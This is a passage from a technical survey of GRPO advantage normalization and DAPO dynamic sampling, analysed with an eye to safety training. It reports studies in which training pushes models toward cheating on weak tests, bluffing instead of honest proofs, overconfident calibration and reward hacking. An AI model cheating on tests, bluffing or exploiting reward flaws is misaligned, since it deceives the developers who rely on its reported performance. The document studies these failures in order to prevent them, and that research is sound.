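Li and colleagues work out a case where a sensible plan fails because of this. They want to train a model not to cheat on programming tasks by passing a weak test without solving the problem. A strong check can catch cheats but is expensive, so it runs on only 28% of the answers that pass the weak test. To make up for missed cheats, each caught cheat gets a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8. For a group with four cheats and four honest failures, they add up the cheats' advantages and divide by the group size. The result is +0.468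 with no checks and −0.468 if every cheat is caught and gets −0.8. With partial checks and the larger penalty, it averages +0.016, so training slightly favors cheating. The limit reduces the effect of the larger penalty, and the cheats that escape the check share in the positive advantages of the rest of the group.

### Experiments on the division

The training runs described here show what the division does to small differences. None of them taught a model a safety rule, though one concerns honesty, which is close to safety. The clearest evidence comes from two studies that switched the division on and off with everything else fixed.

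**A small bonus came to dominate training.** Wang trained Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent had up to 50 moves per attempt and earned 10 for completing the task and 0 for failing. Wang added a small bonus for predicting what the agent would observe next, on the theory that a model that understands its surroundings learns faster. The bonus was 0.1 times the improvement in prediction accuracy since the previous move, so it totaled at most 0.1 per attempt, one hundredth of the reward for success. This table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate, averaged over the last six checks in training.

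| Training set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus, with the division | 49.5% |
| No bonus, without the division | 52.6% |
| Bonus, without the division | 51.6% |
| Bonus, with the division | 1.0% |
| Random bonus of equal variance, with the division | 23.4% |

The bonus ruined the model only when combined with the division. In a group where every attempt failed, the rewards differed mainly in the bonus, and the division turned differences of about 0.1 into advantages of 5 to 9. The model therefore learned to make its surroundings predictable, which led to more failures and so more groups in which only the bonus varied. By the end, its predictions were perfect, but every attempt ran to the 50-move limit without completing the task.

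Wang also varied the bonus weight. At 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 the advantages were about equally large, as expected because λ cancels, and the model collapsed every time. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters collapsed too. Removing the division after a model had collapsed did not restore it, and it scored 0% at 11 further checks. A developer who notices the collapse late may therefore have to return to an earlier version of the model.

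The random bonus separates the effect of noise from the effect of a signal the model can exploit. It had the same variance as the real bonus, but the model could not influence it. With the random bonus, success fell by half but did not collapse.

Two things limit how far these results generalize. Most rows of the table come from a single run. Wang's framework also computed the mean and standard deviation over all the moves of four attempts, up to 200 numbers, instead of over four rewards. The maximum advantage derived above is about 14 for 200 numbers and 1.5 for four, so advantages could be much larger than in an ordinary group of eight. Wang also tried standardizing the bonus separately, as GDPO does, and capping its contribution at the weight of 0.1. The model did not collapse, but it finished at 31.2%, well below the 49.5% it reached with no bonus.

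**Overconfident predictions.** In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can favor an overconfident answer, as a group of two shows. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and one answer gives it a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.9. If the event happens, the 0.9 answer earns 0.118 more than the other. If it doesn't, the 0.9 answer earns 0.693 less. On average, the 0.9 answer earns less, by 0.8 × 0.118 − 0.2 × 0.693 = −0.044. With the division, the better-scoring answer gets +1 and the other −1 in both cases, so the small, frequent gain counts as much as the large, rare loss. The average advantage of the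 0.9 answer becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6.

They found this effect in two experiments. In the first, a minimal model with 99 possible answers learned probabilities for 20 categories of simulated events. With the division, the model gave the lowest available probability to every event less likely than one half and the highest to every other event. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted the outcomes of gene-editing experiments, with four answers per prompt. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same, 67% with the division and 68% without it, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

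Many safety decisions have this structure, though the study is not about safety. Answering a doubtful request is usually slightly more helpful than declining it, but occasionally does serious harm. If the judge detects that harm only in some groups, dividing by each group's standard deviation shrinks the large penalty in those groups and enlarges the small gains in the others.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide weaker evidence in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*. They trained Qwen3 models on 5,000 easy and 5,000 hard mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt. On the easy problems, the answers soon became very similar, the standard deviation of the rewards fell, and dividing by it made training unstable. Removing the division helped. On the hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high and the division made little difference. This fits the account above, but the division they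 removed used the standard deviation of the whole batch, so the experiment does not directly test group-level division.

In image generation, Sun and colleagues replaced the group-level division with a formula that shrinks small advantages and enlarges big ones. With FLUX.1 Dev, their method scored 0.67 on a test of whether images match their prompts, compared with 0.54 for a GRPO method that kept the division. They attribute the lower score to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of making better images. Their method also enlarges big advantages and rescales over the batch, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division.

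In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) switched off the division when they trained models on writing and instruction following, using graded scores between 0 and 1. They report that a separate test supports this choice. Their main results compare models before and after training, so they don't show how much the division matters.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when training teaches a model to bluff. In its main task, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the model can bluff by claiming that it does, which always gets a reward of b. Or it can honestly say that the conclusion doesn't follow and try to prove this, which gets a reward of r if a checker accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. If proofs succeed with probability p, honesty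 gets a higher average reward than bluffing when p × r is greater than b.

Their runs used groups of eight and the mean-centred advantage, and no run with r above this threshold ended with a collapse into bluffing. For one of their models, whose proofs succeeded 77% of the time, the threshold is r = 1.3 × b. They calculate that dividing by the standard deviation would have lowered it to r = b.

A group of one bluff and one attempted proof shows why that would favour honesty. After the division, the better answer gets +1 and the other −1, so an accepted proof gets the same advantage whether r is slightly above b or far above it. The attempted proof's average advantage is p − (1 − p), which is +0.54 for p = 0.77. If only 40% of the proofs succeeded, it would be −0.2, and the bluff would gain probability in these groups however large r was.

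## Dropping the standard deviation

The most direct way to keep trivial differences in reward small is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposed this as part of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which uses r_i − mean as the advantage.

With graded rewards, dropping the standard deviation can make the advantages far smaller. For the eight nearly identical violations scored 0.010 to 0.017, every advantage shrinks by a factor of more than 400. With yes-or-no rewards, dropping it shrinks the update for a group of eight by only a factor of two to three and doesn't change its direction.

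### The separate change to length

Dr. GRPO also changes how the objective treats long answers. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. If two violations have the same advantage but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the downward push, so training discourages long violations less than short ones. Among safe answers with a positive advantage, the same division gives a one-line refusal a stronger upward push per token than a refusal that explains itself and offers an alternative. Liu and colleagues call this the length bias. They remove it by dividing every answer's contribution by the same constant, such as the maximum length allowed.

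A developer can make either change without the other. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) divides by the total length of the group's answers but keeps the standard deviation. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) compares ten GRPO-style methods and reports that the version behind DeepSeek-V3.2 drops the standard deviation but does not divide by the total length. Six of the ten methods keep the standard deviation. Below, "the division" means division by the standard deviation.

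### The size of one group's update

For yes-or-no rewards, we can calculate the exact effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Let q be the fraction of safe answers in a group. The variance of the rewards (the square of the standard deviation) is then q(1 − q). Let D be the average direction that makes the group's safe answers more likely, minus the average direction that makes its violations more likely.

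- Each safe answer has a mean-centred advantage of 1 − q. Safe answers make up a fraction q of the group, so together they contribute q(1 − q) times their average direction.
- Each violation has an advantage of −q. Violations make up a fraction 1 − q, so they contribute −q(1 − q) times theirs.
- The sum is q(1 − q) × D, or std² × D.
- Dividing every advantage by std leaves std × D.

Bay and Yearick call the last line the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds for any group size and any model, at the first update after sampling. Although the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, the update still grows with it, because the update without that division grows with the square of the standard deviation.

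| Safe answers out of 8 | Update with the division | Update without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.331 × D | 0.109 × D | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.433 × D | 0.188 × D | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.484 × D | 0.234 × D | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.500 × D | 0.250 × D | 2.0 |

Groups with five, six and seven safe answers mirror those with three, two and one. When a group's answers are all safe or all violations, every answer gets zero advantage with or without the division, so dropping it does not help.

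Most of the ratio in the last column has little practical effect. The usual optimizer, AdamW, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the recent size of its gradient. Fontana and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by a constant therefore leaves AdamW's updates essentially unchanged. The factor of two shared by all mixed groups thus has almost no effect, and only the variation between 2.0 and 3.0 matters. With eight answers, dividing by the standard deviation can raise the weight of one mixed group relative to another by at most a factor of 1.5. For groups of G answers, the maximum is G / (2√(G − 1)), which is about 1.2 for groups of four and 4 for groups of 64.

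### What each rule optimizes

In very large groups, the fraction of safe answers approaches the safe rate p. Without division by the standard deviation, the update then becomes p(1 − p) × D, which is the gradient of p, as derived earlier for uniform groups. Training this way is therefore gradient ascent on the safe rate itself.

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the update is the gradient of p divided by √(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). So GRPO with large groups performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over the prompts, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

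Both functions are highest when every answer is safe, but they weight gains in the safe rate differently. Raising the safe rate on one prompt from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.02 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.20. Without the division by the standard deviation, both increases add the same amount. The arcsine objective is symmetric, so raising the safe rate from 0 to 0.01 on a prompt where the model always complies also adds 0.20.

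Liu and colleagues call this extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts the difficulty bias. The name can mislead, because the division only narrows the gap between prompts, and one with p = 0.99 still gets a smaller update than one with p = 0.5.

Bay and Yearick calculated how much dividing by the standard deviation would matter on Big-Math, treating the recorded success rates as the model's own. In the limit of large groups, the division would raise the share of the total gradient going to prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with groups of eight, it raised that share only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The division still seemed to help the hardest quarter of the prompts, which reached a mean success rate of 0.99 with it and 0.88 without. Part of that difference may come from step size, because the divided updates are two to three times as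 large at the same learning rate.

### Rare violations

The table shows how strongly training still pushes against the last violations in a model that is already mostly safe. It gives the expected update on a prompt as a share of the expected update on a prompt with p = 0.5, assuming D is the same for both. The figures for groups of eight are averages over all the groups the model might produce, including uniform ones.

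| Safe rate p | G = 8, with the division | G = 8, without | Very large G, with | Very large G, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.999 | 0.0057 | 0.0040 | 0.063 | 0.0040 |

Dropping the division weakens the relative push against rare violations. In groups of eight the loss is about 30%, whereas the large-group formula predicts a loss of 80% at p = 0.99 and more at higher p. The loss is smaller in groups of eight because, on a prompt where violations are rare, nearly every mixed group contains exactly one violation. The standard deviation of such a group is 0.331 whether the model violates the rule once in 100 answers or once in 10,000. As violations become rarer, mixed groups become less frequent, but the update from each one stays the same size. The expected push therefore falls in proportion to the violation rate,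 with or without the division.

Bay and Yearick measure how much of the large-group update a group of a given size produces on average. With eight answers, it is 93% at a safe rate of p = 0.5, 54% at p = 0.95 and about 26% at p = 0.99. Reaching 95% at p = 0.95 takes 69 answers. A developer who keeps dividing by the standard deviation because the arcsine objective favours removing the last few violations therefore gets little of that benefit from small groups.

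The shares in the table matter when prompts differ in p. If every prompt in the training set has p = 0.99, all the gradients are small, and AdamW compensates for much of this by scaling up the updates.

### Severity

Without the division, a violation's advantage in a mixed group depends on its severity. If the group has one violation and seven safe answers, a slight lapse that the judge scores 0.8 gets an advantage of −0.175, and full instructions scored 0 get −0.875. With the division, both would get −2.65. A developer can also give weapons prompts five times the weight of prompts about rude language by multiplying the rewards for weapons prompts by five, which the division would cancel.

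This control is the better argument for dropping the division in safety training. The arcsine objective gives some prompts extra weight based on how often the model currently succeeds on them. It raises the weight of a prompt about mild rudeness with p = 0.99 relative to one about nerve agents with p = 0.5, which few developers would choose.

Very large penalties cause a different problem by shrinking AdamW's later steps. Suppose the gradient of some parameter usually has size 1, and one catastrophic answer with a huge penalty makes it 100 for a single step. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, AdamW's running average of squared gradients rises from 1 to about 11. Later steps on that parameter are then about 3.3 times smaller, and they recover only over thousands of steps, which is longer than many training runs. Capping the total size of the gradient limits the damage, but it also limits the effect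 of the penalty. A penalty of −5 or −10 is probably more useful than −1,000.

### The case for keeping the division

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the most developed defence of dividing by the standard deviation. They interpret the division as a way of choosing a step size for each prompt.

Ge and colleagues' argument concerns curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Long steps overshoot where curvature is high, so a standard rule in optimization sets the step size to one divided by the curvature. Ge and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each answer has a fixed list of features and the parameters set the weight of each feature. They prove that in this model the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). The curvature is therefore close to zero when p is near 0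 or 1, and the optimizer can safely take longer steps on those prompts.

This bound would suggest dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), rather than its square root. But p changes during the step, and the curvature changes with it. The paper shows that within the region one step can reach, the curvature is at most a constant times the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). GRPO's division by the standard deviation matches that bound.

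From this they derive a guarantee on how fast training converges. The guarantee for GRPO is the one for the undivided update times a multiplier, which is 2.5 times the average standard deviation over prompts and training steps. GRPO has the better guarantee when the multiplier is below 1, meaning the average is below 0.4. In their runs the multiplier ended between 0.28 and 0.47. A better guarantee does not prove that GRPO is faster, because the guarantees are only upper limits on how slow training can be. In their experiments the multiplier was below 1 from the start, but the methods performed alike for the first 100 steps.

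Two of their assumptions look doubtful for safety training, though only one seems to matter. They assume that each prompt has a single correct answer, whereas a model can refuse in many ways. The curvature bound still holds. In their simplified model, however many safe answers there are, the curvature of the safe rate is p(1 − p) times the difference between two matrices, one describing the spread of the safe answers' features and the other the spread of the violations' features.

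Ge and colleagues also assume that an update on one prompt has no effect on any other. This was roughly true of their model at the start of training but became less so over time. Safety training relies on updates from other prompts to change the model's behavior on prompts whose groups are all uniform. Ge and colleagues prove a second guarantee without this assumption, but only for a modified algorithm that draws prompts with a high standard deviation more often.

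### What the experiments found

Ge and colleagues also ran the experiment that best isolates the effect of the division. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with the same optimizer and baseline, changing only whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by one standard deviation for the whole batch, or not at all. Each group had eight answers. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over three random seeds.

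| Model and test | Group std | Batch std | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K, easy part | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K, hard part | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH levels 1–5 | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

For the small model, group-level division scored 2 to 4 points higher than no division on all three tests. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 points, so the lead is probably real. If anything, the comparison favored no division, because every method used the learning rate that worked best without division. The lead opened between steps 100 and 300, when some prompts had become easy and others had not.

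The large model showed no difference beyond noise. It solved 68% of its training prompts before training began, so most groups were uniform, and the few mixed ones had similar success rates. In a run on harder problems, dividing by the standard deviation scored about 6 points higher on a competition test, but that run used a single seed. Another method, which keeps the division and rarely draws prompts whose recent groups were uniform, did best on the largely solved set, with 87.1%.

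Dr. GRPO has not clearly beaten GRPO on accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO, but they claim only that it preserves reasoning performance. They removed the length term and the standard deviation together, and one would expect removing the length term alone to shorten wrong answers. Dr. GRPO and GRPO also tied in the eight-benchmark comparison described earlier.

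These results don't necessarily conflict with the damage described in the previous section, because the rewards were different. Ge and colleagues used exact yes-or-no rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation could change the relative weight of mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5, a mild adjustment that may well help. The collapsed household agents and the overconfident predictors both had graded rewards, where the division can enlarge a small difference far more. For a safety reward, the choice therefore depends mainly on the judge. With reliable yes-or-no verdicts and groups of eight, keeping or dropping the division should make little difference. With graded scores, or several rewards added together, dropping it is safer.

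### Options in between

A developer can subtract each group's mean, then divide every advantage by one standard deviation computed over the whole batch. Liu and colleagues point out that this is the ordinary way to normalize advantages in reinforcement learning. It causes no difficulty bias within a batch because all prompts share the same divisor. Advantages in near-uniform groups stay small as long as other rewards in the batch differ substantially.

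The weakness of dividing by the batch's standard deviation is that the strength of a correction depends on which other prompts are in the batch. In a batch of 16 groups of eight where one of the 128 answers is a violation, the standard deviation of all the rewards is 0.088, so the violation gets −0.875 / 0.088 = −9.9, nearly four times its advantage under GRPO. If eight of the other 15 groups contain only violations, the standard deviation rises to 0.5 and the same answer gets −1.75. A nearly safe model would therefore be corrected very strongly for its rare violations. That may be welcome, but a false alarm from the judge would also get −9.9. This may be one reason dividing by the batch's standard deviation made training unstable on the easy mathematics problems discussed earlier. In the runs by Ge and colleagues, the batch-wide version finished between the other two for the small model,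 about 1 to 1.6 points ahead of no division.

With a floor on the standard deviation, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. With scores from 0 to 1, groups of eight and a floor of 0.1, a mixed group with yes-or-no rewards keeps its usual advantages, because its standard deviation is at least 0.331. Among the eight near-identical violations, the top answer's advantage drops from +1.53 to +0.035. An eps of 0.1 has a similar effect on the near-uniform group, but it also shrinks the advantages in mixed groups.

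The floor also restores some control over summed rewards. If all eight answers are violations and helpfulness counts with a weight of 0.1, the most helpful violation gets +0.35 instead of +1.53. With a helpfulness weight of 1 the floor changes nothing, because the standard deviation is already 0.229. A floor needs adjusting to the group size as well. In a group of 64, a lone violation gives a standard deviation of only 0.124. (These numbers follow from the formula, and a training run could turn up problems that it does not show.)

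Multiplying all mean-centred advantages by a fixed factor of 2 would give an evenly split group the same advantages as GRPO, ±1. With AdamW and no KL penalty, this has almost no effect, for the reason Fontana and colleagues give. They note an exception when gradients are very small. AdamW has its own small constant in the denominator, usually 0.00000001, but some reinforcement learning code sets it to 0.00001, which makes the steps for those gradients smaller.

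The scale matters more when there is a KL penalty. In mixed groups of eight, dropping the division makes the reward term two to three times smaller while the penalty stays the same size, so the pull toward the reference model becomes relatively stronger. If the reference model complied with harmful requests, dropping the division without changing the KL coefficient also slows the model's progress toward refusing them. Multiplying the advantages by 2 or 3, or dividing the KL coefficient by the same number, corrects this.

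## Filtering out uniform groups

Uniform groups take up places in the batch but contribute nothing to the reward gradient, with or without the division. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed discarding them and sampling more prompts until the batch is full. This step, called dynamic sampling, is one of four changes to GRPO that make up the DAPO training method.

### How dynamic sampling works

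One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a set of prompts and sample G answers to each from the current model. Yu and colleagues used batches of 512 prompts with 16 answers each.
2. Score every answer. In DAPO a program compares the answer with the known solution and gives 1 or −1.
3. Discard every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and put the rest in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds too few groups, go back to the first step with new prompts. The model does not change in the meantime, so every answer in the buffer comes from the same version of it.
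5. When the buffer is full, compute the standardized advantages and update the model.

When a prompt is discarded, another prompt takes its place in that step. The discarded prompt is not sampled again until the training loop reaches it in a later step.

Yu and colleagues introduced the filter because the share of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training. This left fewer groups to determine each update, so the updates became noisier. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 30% with unmodified GRPO. The filter, called dynamic sampling, came last and raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change.

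The filter's gain was smaller in reruns. verl's *Recipe* (2025), which documents DAPO in the training library DAPO was built on, lists 52% on AIME 2024 with dynamic sampling and 50% without. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so two points is less than one problem. The change made before the filter, averaging the loss over tokens instead of over answers, gained one point in the original sequence and six in the reruns, although the weakest rerun used different hardware and software.

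Yu and colleagues report that the extra sampling added little to the total training time. Their system waits for the longest answer in each round, so additional shorter answers add little waiting time, and the model needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy.

### What the filter changes in an update

A uniform group adds zero to the reward gradient whether it stays in the batch or not, so discarding it teaches the model nothing new. What changes is the average. Let m be the share of sampled groups that are mixed. Because uniform groups contribute zero,

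average update over all groups = m × average update over mixed groups

A filtered batch contains only mixed groups, so its expected reward gradient is the unfiltered one divided by m. The factor 1/m is the same for every prompt, so the filter doesn't change the expected direction of the update. AdamW undoes most of the change in size, as it does for any constant factor.

Dynamic sampling helps mainly by reducing gradient noise. If one group in five is mixed, a filtered batch of 512 groups contains as much information as an unfiltered batch of about 2,560. Dynamic sampling is therefore close to training with a larger batch, except that the optimizer skips the groups that contribute nothing.

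Skipping uniform groups can save a lot of computation. In the tool-calling experiments of Liu and colleagues, about 80% of groups were uniform, and updating the model took three to five times as much computation as generating the answers. If it takes four times as much, each batch takes 1 unit to generate and 4 to train on. Only a fifth of the groups are mixed, so five batches must be generated to get one full batch of mixed groups. Without the filter, the model trains on all five, which takes 25 units in total. With the filter, it trains only on the mixed groups, which takes 5 units for generation and 4 for training, or 9 in total. The saving is smaller when long answers make generation the larger part of the computation.

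The filter changes the effect of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus because these terms do not depend on the rewards. Both terms then act only on the prompts the filter keeps. DAPO has no KL penalty, but a developer can combine the filter with one. The reward term then becomes 1/m times as large while the penalty stays about the same size, so with one mixed group in five, the pull toward the reference model is about five times weaker relative to the reward term.

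Whether filtering helps depends on the reference model. If that model complied with harmful requests, the filter removes a KL penalty that pulls the trained model back toward complying. If it refused them and the current training is mostly about mathematics, the filter removes the only term that was still preserving the refusals.

### Safety prompts in a mixed batch

Suppose a batch of 512 prompts is half safety and half mathematics, and 10% of the safety groups and 60% of the mathematics groups are mixed. The unfiltered batch contains about 26 mixed safety groups and 154 mixed mathematics groups. A filtered batch of the same size contains about 73 and 439.

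Filtering has cut the safety share of the batch from 50% to 14%, but safety's share of the reward gradient is about the same, because safety supplied only 14% of the useful groups before the filter as well. Filtering reveals an imbalance that the even split in the data had hidden.

A quota on the kept groups would restore the split. If half of the 512 kept groups must come from safety prompts, the sampler has to draw about 2,560 safety prompts per step, and safety gets six times as much weight relative to mathematics as before. This changes the training objective, which may be sensible, but the quota requires more sampling as the model becomes safer.

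Prompts with different safe rates take up unequal shares of the batch in the same way. If a third of the prompts have p = 0.001, a third p = 0.01 and a third p = 0.5, then with groups of eight the last third fills 92% of the places and the first third less than 1%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes DAPO for this, arguing that a fixed group size makes hard prompts almost certain to drop out and concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. The updates do come mostly from those problems, but the same is true of GRPO without the filter.

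Filtering out uniform groups leaves two gaps in safety training. If the model always fulfils a harmful request, every group for that request is all-violation and is dropped, so the prompts where the model most needs correction never enter the batch. If the model always refuses the request, every group is free of violations and is also dropped, so the model gets no practice in refusing.

The second gap is partly self-correcting, because DAPO still samples and scores every prompt before deciding whether to keep it. If training on other tasks lowers the safe rate on a prompt from 0.9999 to 0.99, the share of mixed groups rises from one in 1,250 to one in 13, and the prompt starts to enter the batch again. A request the model always fulfils can also re-enter the batch if refusals learned on similar prompts carry over to it. The best defence of the filter is that it uses each update on groups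 the model can learn from now, without permanently excluding any prompt.

### The price of a mixed group

At p = 0.01, the sampler needs about 13 groups of eight, or 104 answers, to get one mixed group. At p = 0.001, it needs about 125 groups, or 1,000 answers.

Larger groups do not reduce the number of answers needed to get a mixed group. With 16 answers per group and a probability p = 0.01 that an answer is safe, getting a mixed group takes about 108 answers on average. When p is this small, a mixed group usually contains just one safe answer, and finding one takes about 1/p answers regardless of group size.

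In mathematics, a short program can check the discarded answers with very little compute, but in safety training the judge is often another language model, which has to grade all 1,000 answers to find one group to keep.

Implementations therefore need to limit the number of sampling rounds. In its example configuration, verl draws 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512 and stops with an error after ten rounds, or 15,360 groups. If every prompt had p = 0.001 and groups had eight answers, ten rounds would yield only about 122 mixed groups. The error message includes advice to check whether the data are too difficult. But p = 0.999 gives the same count, so in safety training the error may mean the model has almost stopped breaking the rule.

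At that stage the judge's mistakes matter more than the model's. Suppose the model violates the rule once in 10,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. About ten of every eleven kept groups are then kept because of a false alarm. The filter doesn't change that proportion, but it fills the whole batch with kept groups, which gives a precise estimate of a mostly wrong update direction.

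### Which quantity the filter checks

A group of answers to a mathematics problem is uniform if all are correct or all are wrong, but when the reward has several parts, uniformity depends on which metric is compared. The trainer code in *DAPO代码实现浅析* (qlhh, 2025), a commented walkthrough of verl's implementation, computes the standard deviation of a chosen metric within each group and keeps the group if it is above zero. The example configuration uses the metric "acc", which records only the checker's verdict. Other settings use the total reward.

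Filtering on the verdict and filtering on the total reward can give different results even on math problems, because DAPO adds a penalty for very long answers. If all 16 answers are wrong and only some are too long, the verdicts are identical but the total rewards differ. Filtering on the verdict drops this group, but filtering on the total keeps it, and dividing by the standard deviation then turns a difference in length into full-sized advantages. NVIDIA's NeMo RL library computes the standard deviation from the rewards, according to the company's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*.

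When a developer adds a helpfulness score to a safety score, the choice has larger consequences.

| Group, with helpfulness varying | Filter on the safety verdict | Filter on the total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, all violations | Drops it | Keeps it, and training reinforces the most helpful violation |
| Harmful prompt, no violations | Drops it, so the model can't learn to refuse more helpfully | Keeps it |
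| Benign prompt, no violations | Drops it, and with it the pressure against over-refusal | Keeps it |

Neither column is right in every case. A safer rule is to drop all-violation groups on harmful prompts and keep every other group whose total rewards differ. This would stop training from rewarding the clearest weapons instructions, a problem that neither different weights nor GDPO could fully solve, but the model would still learn nothing about refusing from the dropped groups.

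verl can also put the KL penalty into the reward. If the filter then checks this final reward, almost every group passes, because differently worded answers get slightly different penalties.

### Near-uniform groups pass

Requiring a standard deviation above zero removes only groups whose scores are all equal. The eight violations scored 0.010 to 0.017 have a standard deviation of 0.0023, so they pass the filter, and dividing by that standard deviation still gives the top one +1.53. Graded scores almost never tie exactly, so the filter removes almost none of these groups. In a batch that mixes yes-or-no tasks with graded ones, the filter can even make things worse, because it discards the exact ties and replaces some of them with near-uniform groups.

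Sun and colleagues recommend filtering out prompts with low reward variance, although they did not test this and changed the advantage formula instead. A minimum standard deviation of 0.1 would remove the eight near-identical violations and keep every mixed group of eight with yes-or-no rewards. Too high a minimum would remove the groups that matter most for training a nearly safe model, those with a single violation. A minimum variance of 0.2, for example, would keep only groups with three to five safe answers out of eight.

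Hecate0821 (2025), in *[trainer] feat*, a proposed change to verl, keeps a group only if some rewards are positive and others are zero or negative. This test works for rewards of 1 and 0, but it would discard every group if a judge scored from 0.1 to 0.8, because none of its scores are zero or negative. The proposal also lets developers supply their own test, which a safety judge with graded scores would need.

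Dropping the division is simpler than tuning a threshold. Near-uniform groups then still pass, but their advantages stay tiny.

### Kept groups are not typical groups

The filter also affects how well a group's mean estimates the prompt's true success rate, p. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean-centred advantage with the ideal one, reward minus p, in mixed groups only. Its main theorem is that, on average, a group's advantages are too low when p is below one half, too high when p is above it, and correct when p is exactly one half.

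The cause is easy to see in the extreme case. A mixed group of eight contains at least one safe answer, so its mean is at least 0.125. If p = 0.01, the mean is too high in every mixed group, and every advantage is too low. On average the mean is

p(1 − p^(G−1)) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

which is 0.129 for p = 0.01 and G = 8. A safe answer then gets +0.87 on average instead of +0.99, and a violation gets −0.13 instead of −0.01. At p = 0.99 the numbers are reversed, so a rare violation gets −0.87 instead of −0.99. Yang and colleagues conclude that training underweights correct answers to hard prompts and punishes wrong answers to easy prompts too little.

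Dividing by the standard deviation provably doesn't remove the error. At p = 0.01, a safe answer's ideal standardized advantage would be 9.95, but no answer in a group of eight can get more than 2.65. A version of the theorem also covers graded rewards, where the bias appears whenever selecting groups by how much their rewards differ shifts the average group mean.

As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the bias exists only among the kept groups. Averaged over all groups, the baseline is correct. At p = 0.01, a violation in a mixed group gets −0.13 where −0.01 would be right, but about 93% of violations fall in uniform groups and get 0. The two errors cancel, apart from the factor of 7/8 derived earlier. Refilling the batch preserves this balance because it multiplies every prompt's expected update by the same 1/m. So the bias in the kept groups does not mean that the filter sends training in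 the wrong direction.

The HA-DW correction is therefore better understood as a deliberate change in emphasis. It keeps a running estimate C of the model's recent success rate. If a group's success rate is below C, it enlarges the advantages of the correct answers and shrinks those of the wrong ones, and above C it does the reverse. It does this by multiplying each advantage by e^(±kd), where d is the distance between the group's success rate and C, and k is a constant. With C = 0.5 and k = 1, a lone safe answer or a lone violation in a group of eight gets about 1.45 times its usual advantage.

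Yang and colleagues report the average score on five mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with HA-DW | DAPO | DAPO with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 53.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 | 26.5 | 28.1 |

HA-DW improves scores by 1.4 to 2.9 points. With HA-DW, the smaller Qwen model trained with GRPO gained 3.4 points on the hard problems of one test and changed little on the easier ones. Replacing C with a fixed threshold gave 47.8 to 48.1 for that model, so more than half of the improvement does not depend on tracking the model's history. In the table, DAPO beats GRPO by only about one point or less, even though DAPO includes several changes besides the filter.

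HA-DW would work against its purpose on a nearly safe model. If training is unfiltered and C reaches 0.99, a group with one violation in eight has a success rate of 0.875, which is below C. The method then treats the prompt as hard and shrinks the violation's advantage by about 11%. It would shrink the advantage of every violation in a mixed group of eight, because no such group can have a success rate above 0.875.

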